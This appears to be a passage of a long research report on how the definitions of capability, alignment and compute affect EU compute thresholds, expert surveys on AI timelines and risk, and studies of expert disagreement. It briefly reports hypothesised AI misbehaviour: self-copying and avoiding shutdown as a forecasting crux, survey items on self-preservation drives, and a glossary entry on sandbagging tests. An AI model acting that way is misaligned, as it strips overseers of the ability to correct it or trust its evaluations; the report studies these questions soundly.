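Some critics think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and raising the threshold would not address that concern. Epoch AI says that when the EU drafted the Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. Since then, developers have come to rely on methods that improve a model more per operation or that the usual compute counts omit.

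Epoch's main evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA-diamond and 50% on MATH-level-5. The model o1, which had extra training in reasoning and spent longer on each answer, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published these quantities, and Epoch says it is guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of o1's extra training from the effect of its longer answering time.

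DeepSeek's figures are firmer. According to the R1 paper, reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, from 15.6% to 71% on the problems of a mathematics competition. Epoch estimates that this took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. A fifth more compute would take a model from 9 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.08 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. A model that started at 8 × 10^24 could improve just as much and stay below the threshold.

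Training thresholds do not count inference compute, the computing that a model uses when it answers. Heron uses two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If its developer lets it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning for a problem instead of 1,000, the compute per problem rises a hundredfold and Heron may solve far more problems, but its training compute is unchanged. Once Heron has processed 4.5 × 10^13 tokens for its users, running it has taken as many operations as pretraining it. Tools and harnesses also raise performance without further training, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Epoch's example is Claude Code, a programming product in which Anthropic gives its Claude model access to external tools and databases.

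People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept these points, but reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, but considers compute useful as one of several triggers for testing until capability thresholds mature. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, but still call training compute the best available proxy before deployment. Companies that rent out chips, and other outsiders, could help check how much compute a developer used without seeing its secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so the rules fall on the developers with the most money. Epoch AI agrees that the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers who spend the most compute.

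Using compute only as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it predicts capability badly, because a first filter can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a final judgement. In Europe, a provider can contest the presumption if the filter catches a harmless model, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the filter misses. The second mistake is harder to correct, however. A provider knows when its model is above the threshold and has a strong reason to object. Below the threshold, the Commission or its scientific advisers first have to notice that a model is unusually capable, and perhaps nobody has run the tests that would show it.

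Erben and colleagues intend the threshold to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the reply also depends on regulators updating it over time. Epoch estimates that pretraining compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the largest run two and a half years after a threshold takes effect will be 32 to 56 times as large as the largest run at the start, and a threshold that once caught only the leading models will catch many ordinary ones too. Epoch adds that updating the threshold would be enough if pretraining methods were only becoming more efficient. Because developers are also changing which kinds of computing they use, regulators would have to revise the counting rules as well, and figures from before and after a revision would no longer measure the same thing.

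## How survey answers change with the definition

Researchers can test whether the definition of a term changes people's forecasts by describing nearly the same event in two ways, putting each description to similar people and comparing the answers. The clearest comparison comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

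### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, and others when "full automation of labor" will become possible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labor as possible when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

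Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi quotes the instructions for the tasks question, which tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

Respondents put the occupations date decades later than the tasks date. Taken literally, the definitions imply that it should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

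| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that about 10% of the researchers invited replied and that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. These weaknesses affect both dates but are unlikely to explain the gap between them, because the people who answered the two questions came from the same pool.

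### Why the dates are so far apart

Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but think differences in definition and framing may contribute. A literal reading would put the occupations date first or make the dates equal, so framing could account for the whole gap.

Respondents who read about occupations may think about adoption despite the wording. They may picture hospitals replacing surgeons, and the lawsuits and strikes that might follow, when the question is only whether a machine could do the surgery. Specialists have read the question this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that full automation of labour requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, whereas the 2017 paper requires only that people could build the machines.

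The words "task" and "occupation" may also bring different examples to mind. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result, such as translating a page, which machines already do well, while "occupation" suggests a whole job, including the emergencies and difficult colleagues. A respondent asked about any occupation may look for the one that will be hardest to automate and give the date for that. "Every task" covers the hardest parts of that job too, but the respondent may not think of them.

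Part of the gap comes from how AI Impacts calculates the dates. It fits a curve to each person's probabilities, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. In the 2016 survey, the average probability that machines could do every task was 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45, a rise of about 1.1 percentage points a year. At that rate, a wording that lowers everyone's probability by 10 points delays the reported date by nine years. If the curve rises by only half a point a year, the delay is 20 years. But even at that slower rate, a gap of 56 years would require a 28-point difference in probability, so the answers themselves differ and the calculation enlarges the difference.

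AI Impacts could test the framing explanation by asking the same people both questions side by side. If respondents then gave closer dates, framing would explain most of the gap. If they kept the dates apart and could explain why, the definitions would differ in some way that isn't clear from reading them literally.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* deals with the problem by combining the questions. It suggests reporting a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows the uncertainty better than a single year would, but combining the questions hides the effect of their wording.

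A stricter threshold can also push back the forecast date because it requires AI to do more. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years. These answers are consistent, since the hardest tasks should take longest, and they suggest that forecasts depend heavily on whether a definition requires AI to do "every" task.

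Other changes of wording made little difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used the wording "every or almost every task", a looser condition than AI Impacts uses. The forecast date was 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an average chance of 18.3% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of this question, the average was 18.2%.

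The form of a question can matter more than its definitions. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave these outcomes at least a 10% chance. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The samples were different, but even one person could consistently give both kinds of answer, since someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry most about deepfakes.

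### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Forecasters have no single definition of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term that companies have written into contracts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as an AI system that is on sale and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote on the same page gives a different definition: a commercial system must beat the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The footnote mentions no cost limit.

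The institute put its question to a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and to superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. A Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 used a looser definition and got much earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

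| Survey | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | people could build machines for every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | a system on sale outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
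| Cybernews, October 2026 | a system matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists; another 44% expect it within five years |

The definitions do not explain all these differences. The institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost than human labour, so in those respects it is easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply", but its date is eight years later than 2042. This may be partly because it requires the system to be on sale and to outperform strong professionals. However, the surveys also differ in whom they ask and how they combine the answers. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers, while AI Impacts surveys only people who publish AI research. The institute reports the median expert's answer, and AI Impacts averages all respondents' curves.

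The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. This is halfway between the experts' figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall date is around 2057. Ignoring the condition therefore makes the forecast about seven years too early, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

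The forecast is also about what panelists will say. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks most of her colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2050. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the announcement of the panel, records an earlier dispute over this. The institute had reported another result as a plain probability, and after criticism it restored the wording of the question. The average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree.

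Comparisons within one survey separate these effects better. Among the same Cybernews respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, but only 5.9% said the same of "artificial superintelligence", which would far surpass the best human experts. In the institute's survey, different groups answered the same question about when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that forecasts depended on which conference a respondent attended.

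### Knowing the terms and fearing the risk

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether people who know the vocabulary of AI safety assess AI risk differently, as they might if unfamiliar words cause some of the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship.

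Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety. "Scalable oversight" refers to ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. "Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

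| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the paper's results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many respondents also barely knew some specialist terms from machine learning itself. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing a model by its average error on the training data.

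How familiar researchers say they are with AI safety also depends on how the question defines it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey that defined it broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. On average, researchers said they were moderately familiar with it. Someone who works on making models reliable could truthfully give that answer without knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

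Field found that people who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. The first group had at most about 26 people, so 15% is roughly four of them.

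He suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation doesn't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety or work in it. The safety researchers alone could produce most of the correlation. On a five-point scale, they gave the claim that risks are overstated an average rating of 1.57, while everyone else gave it about 3.3. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 across the sample. The difference between the two groups would give a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated within each group.

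Another result suggests that people can accept an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew the term "instrumental convergence" even a little, so at least 14% of respondents accepted the idea without knowing the term.

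Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of causation than a correlation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had an effect.

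The experiment can't rule out an effect either. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a comparison of final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after is more sensitive but could still miss a small change. Participants also spent only a few minutes with an essay, which is not the same as learning what the terms mean.

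How worried these experts seem depends partly on the statement they respond to. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They may think the risk deserves attention but some people exaggerate it.

### Disagreement under one wording

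Experts who answer the same question still disagree widely. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, about half the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe below 10%, while 26% put it at 25% or higher. Even on the question about eight-hour software tasks, which had a precise, operational definition, the three groups' median answers differed by up to nine years.

Some of these differences may come from how respondents interpret the question rather than from disagreement about the risk. One researcher might take "severe disempowerment" to mean a dictatorship run by machines, while another imagines a world where people rarely make important decisions. A survey that varies the wording shows how much the answers depend on it, but doesn't ensure that respondents interpret each version the same way.

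To test whether a shared definition brings experts' forecasts closer together, researchers would have to ask for forecasts based on each expert's own understanding of a term, agree on a definition with the experts, and ask again. They would also need a comparison group that reconsiders its forecasts without a new definition, since people may change their answers simply because they are asked again. None of these surveys did this. Delphi panels ask experts to revise their answers but also show them the rest of the group's views, which may bring their answers closer even without a shared definition.

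## How much disagreement about AI risk is about words

Surveys that vary the wording don't show how many actual arguments depend on a definition. Two studies have looked directly at why people disagree. One used language models to compare the reasoning of podcast guests, and the other had people with opposing views work together for eight weeks. Both found that most of the disagreement was about what people expect to happen and why. However, the first study's method can miss disputes about words, and the second set its main definition at the start.

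### Arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include AI researchers, executives and critics. They covered all but two of the 493 episodes released from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, usually four to seven for each argument. The models sorted the premises into five types:

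- Definitions set out what a term covers. For Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, true connection requires being deeply seen and understood.
- Facts concern the present or the past. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
- Forecasts concern the future. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually.
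- Causes link one thing to another. LeCun also argued that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AI systems, as a spam filter does.
- Values concern what is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human interaction to interaction with AI.

Speakers leave many premises unstated, so the models added those that an argument needed to make sense. About 40% of the definitions were implicit, compared with 9% of the facts.

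Koçak and colleagues then chose three debates, on existential risk, jobs, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. In each, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, even if the two had never met. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, to find premises that made incompatible claims about the same proposition. The models then separated "root" disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement.

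LeCun and Yampolskiy had seven disagreements, three of which did not depend on any of the others. These three were about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that allows no second chance. The other four depended on the first of these. One was about whether AI safety is more like improving a turbojet or building a perpetual motion machine.

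### What the opponents disagreed about

The table gives the average share of root disagreements of each type. The figures in brackets give each type's share of all premises, which is the share of root disagreements it would have if people disputed every type equally often.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
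| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causes and forecasts make up two-thirds of the roots in the existential risk debate. Definitions make up 4.0%, slightly less than their share of the premises, and the difference could be due to chance. Definitions hardly appear in the jobs debate, where forecasts alone make up nearly half of the roots. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average can still call for urgent action.

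Definitions and values matter more in the debate on companionship. Kuyda said that 80% of conversations with her company's chatbot make users feel better immediately. Huberman doesn't dispute such results in his argument, because he objects to replacing human contact with AI at all.

However, the larger role of definitions in this debate is uncertain. The pairs come from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, and each conclusion appears in many pairs. A test that treats every pair as independent puts the definitional share 3.3 to 9.5 percentage points above the expected level. Koçak and colleagues instead drew repeated random samples of the conclusions, which gave a range from 1.1 points below that level to 16.7 points above it.

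### Disputes the method can miss

The study counts a disagreement as definitional only if two arguments make incompatible claims about what a term means. This excludes verbal disputes like the one between the engineer, who uses "capability" for test scores, and the economist, who uses it for output. If the models detect the two meanings, they will drop the pair because both conclusions can be true. Otherwise, they will probably record a disagreement about facts.

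The models dropped 18% of the opposed pairs on existential risk, 63% on jobs and 74% on companionship because the conclusions didn't contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues take the high figure for companionship as a sign that the two sides are making different claims. But many of these pairs needn't involve any misunderstanding about words. An optimist who expects robots to care for old people and a pessimist who fears that chatbots will manipulate lonely users can both be right.

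By a rough calculation, if none of the dropped pairs were verbal disputes, definitions would account for about 3% of opposed pairs on existential risk (4.0% of the 82% that remained). If all of them were, definitions would account for about 21%. The same calculation gives 0.1% to 63% for jobs and 3% to 77% for companionship. The study therefore supports the view that disputes over existential risk are mostly substantive, but provides little evidence about the other two debates.

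Even the upper figures could be too low, because the models may have classified some disagreements about words as factual or causal. The economist Paul Krugman said that he doesn't see robots taking all our jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, said that software can replace routine office jobs such as data entry. The study lists these statements as a root disagreement about whether AI is displacing many workers now, but they are compatible, because firms may still employ people for work that software could do. Krugman was talking about what is happening in the economy and Lee about what the technology can do, which is the difference between the economist's and the engineer's sense of capability.

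LeCun and Yampolskiy may also be applying different standards. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are "manageable", and Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% a year, it would add up to about 9.5% over a century. Two people could accept these figures, and one could call the risk manageable while the other said it wasn't under control. LeCun and Yampolskiy probably disagree about the figures too, so their dispute is at most partly about words.

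Definitions can also be part of a causal argument. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this for companionship, where the claim that AI can only simulate a relationship depends partly on what counts as a genuine one. Similarly, in the debate on existential risk, four optimists argued that genuine intelligence involves weighing many goals, so a superintelligent system would not pursue a single goal to the point of catastrophe. Twelve pessimists argued that a very capable system could have goals that leave no place for humans. Chalmers's test for verbal disputes would have both sides give up the word "intelligence". The optimists could still claim that any system able to destroy the world would also consider human values, and the pessimists would still deny it, so they disagree about more than the word.

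### How reliable the classification is

Koçak and colleagues answer a related objection, that speakers often leave their values unstated and a study of transcripts could mistake silence for agreement. They reply that the models recover implicit premises, and that a separate project, in which opponents talked to each other directly for months, reached the same conclusion. The first reply also applies to definitions, but a model may infer an unstated definition incorrectly, for example by interpreting a word in its ordinary sense for both speakers when one of them means it in a specialist sense.

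Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted from 30 of the summaries. They found no invented content and accepted 196 of the arguments without reservation. This is good evidence that the models extracted arguments accurately from the summaries, although models had written the summaries too. The students did not check the later steps, in which the models decided whether two arguments conflict, what type of premise they conflict over, and which disagreements are roots.

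For those steps, two models worked separately and a third made the final decision. Koçak and colleagues report that, on existential risk, the first two models found the same conflict 74% of the time and, when they did, agreed on its type 85% of the time. Errors of this size are unlikely to change the finding that disagreements about causes far outnumber those about definitions, but they could change a small share considerably. If 5% of the roots that the models assigned to other types were really definitional, the definitional share would rise from 4% to about 9%.

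The choice of podcast may also reduce the number of misunderstandings. Koçak and colleagues say that Fridman tries to clear up ambiguous terms as he interviews guests, whereas a committee drafting a policy may have nobody who does this.

### Eight weeks of argument

The separate project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after a forecasting tournament that ended with AI experts and superforecasters in wide disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), was published in *Risk Analysis*.

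The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

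| Question | Concerned group's median | Sceptical group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same chance, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years, defined more broadly | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

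The project precisely defined "existential catastrophe" as human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion, or its population below one million, for at least a million years. Different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 20% and 0.12%. The groups could also summarise each other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the gap.

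It is unclear whether the discussions caused the small change in the concerned group's forecast. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Such a small change is not unusual for this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars who had completed such projects on various subjects, found that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner.

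### What would change their minds

Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts and would usually be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. For a typical pair with one member from each group, knowing the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

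The two groups also had different cruxes. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Using this definition, the two groups made almost the same forecast for powerful AI. They disagreed about what would follow, including how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and how well society would respond.

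### What counts as a bad outcome

The groups were much closer on the broader question about the next 1,000 years. That question included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10, if AI was the cause. The concerned group's final forecast was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but only a third higher on the broader question.

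The broader question changes both the outcome and the period, so the separate effect of each is unclear. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. The shorter period would then reduce their forecast by a factor of 13, and the narrower outcome by a further factor of 19, to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues report only that the sceptics spread their probability more evenly than the concerned group, so the actual split between the two effects may be quite different.

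The comparison also doesn't show that the groups had been arguing about a word, because both had answered the original question under the same definition. But "sceptical about AI risk" is a misleading description of people who put the chance of severe harm at 30%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Someone in the concerned group might agree on the probability and call it low.

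The Forecasting Research Institute lists better definitions among the things that could change its results. It concedes that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. One reader of its summary on the forum LessWrong was confused by how the institute defined some of the cruxes. The reader also thought that one of the criteria for a dangerous capability was much harder to meet than the others.

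### Where the two studies agree

Both studies trace the disagreement over existential risk mainly to differences in long-range forecasts and in beliefs about how advanced AI would behave. They used very different methods, which makes this result more credible. But both deliberately compared people with opposing views, so neither measures how much experts in general disagree, or why.

The collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues is weaker evidence about the role of moral values than Koçak and colleagues suggest. They cite it as independent evidence that moral conflict does not drive the dispute, but none of the four hypotheses Rosenberg and colleagues use to organise their results is about moral values. The fourth is about worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight.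 Koçak and colleagues have no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, so they would classify them as disagreements about values.

The studies also seem to differ on how much evidence could help. Koçak and colleagues argue that people can revise their forecasts as evidence arrives and settle causal questions through research. In the collaboration, answering one of the best questions available by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap.

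Neither study shows how much of the disagreement comes from the words "capability", "alignment" and "compute". Koçak and colleagues classified 427 conclusions under the pace of AI development and 324 under alignment and control, but they didn't compare opposing arguments on either topic. Only one conclusion fell under hardware and computing infrastructure. They recorded speakers' professions in broad groups such as "academic" and "industry leader", which don't separate computer scientists from economists or lawyers. The Forecasting Research Institute grouped people by their level of concern. It found that questions about alignment mattered more to one group than to the other, but didn't test whether the two groups meant the same thing by "alignment".

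Koçak and colleagues have published their data and instructions, so other researchers could extend the analysis. There are 27,250 possible pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the pace of development and 16,728 on alignment, including some pairs in which both conclusions come from the same speaker. The first step would have to change so that the models keep the pairs that don't contradict each other and check whether both speakers use the same word, and in what sense. People from each field would then need to check a sample of the results against the original interviews.

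## Whether glossaries and standards reduce misunderstanding

Standards bodies, governments and researchers have published vocabularies for AI, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these vocabularies brings people who assess AI risk closer to agreement. The available evidence is indirect and consists of the vocabulary entries themselves, requests for clearer terms, and experiments on how people read climate reports.

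### Four shared vocabularies

The most formal vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards through committees of national members. ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called 22989, to help people write other standards and to help companies, public agencies and charities communicate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023) is the European edition, and the British standard is identical to the international text.

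*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects existing definitions in a spreadsheet and often lists several for the same term, each with its source. Readers can see that a term has competing meanings, but they have to decide which one to use.

The European Union and the United States published a joint list of 65 terms in May 2023 through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. Officials chose terms they considered important for regulating AI according to its risks, and drew on documents from both sides.

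The glossary that deals most directly with AI risk is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl worked with more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

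### Capability, alignment and compute in the glossaries

The ISO/IEC standard dates from July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its table of contents lists sections on expert systems, genetic algorithms, reliability and controllability, but none on capability or alignment. It also lists sections on cloud computing and specialised chips, but none on the number of operations used in training. The safety report has entries for capability, alignment and compute.

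| Term | Definition in the 2026 safety report | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | the tasks or functions that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions | which conditions, and at what cost |
| Alignment | a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms | whose intentions, values or norms |
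| Compute | the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and run AI systems | which quantity to measure, and in what unit |

Under this definition of capabilities, Heron's results of 30% with a plain prompt and 65% with better tools are both correct, because the conditions differ. The glossary's entry for sandbagging is more specific. It describes a system that performs below its capabilities on a test, which is possible only if a capability is more than a test score. A reader therefore has to combine the two entries to find out which sense Bengio and colleagues mean. Neither entry covers the economist's question about cost or the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

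The definition treats alignment as a propensity, so a model that tries to answer correctly and fails lacks a capability but isn't misaligned. Engineers who count every false answer as a failure of alignment use the word differently. The entry doesn't specify whom the system should align with, which may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. This describes usage accurately, but an auditor would still need to know which target applies.

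The glossary defines "compute" in the hardware sense, but its separate entry for "FLOP" describes floating-point operations as a measure often used for training compute. Someone who looked up only "compute" might describe Heron's compute as 3,000 chips, while someone who looked up "FLOP" would give 9 × 10^24 operations. The glossary has no entry for FLOP/s. The "compute" entry also begins with an almost circular definition, "computational resources", and only the examples that follow add information.

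The glossary's definition of "frontier AI" is more clearly circular. It describes frontier AI as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced AI. To apply this definition, readers must already have a way to measure capability and a list of the most advanced systems.

The entry for "systemic risks" shows how a glossary could prevent misunderstanding. Bengio and colleagues use the term for risks that arise from changes in people's behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They add a one-sentence warning that the EU AI Act uses the same term for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The two meanings are almost opposite. If Heron helped a criminal break into a hospital's network, a lawyer might call this a systemic risk under the Act, while a reader of the safety report would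 put it in another category.

### Who has asked for clearer terms

*AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda that ranked a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness, is the best-documented evidence of demand. Its researchers first interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up about 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop with 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take. Two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. The formula was

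cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

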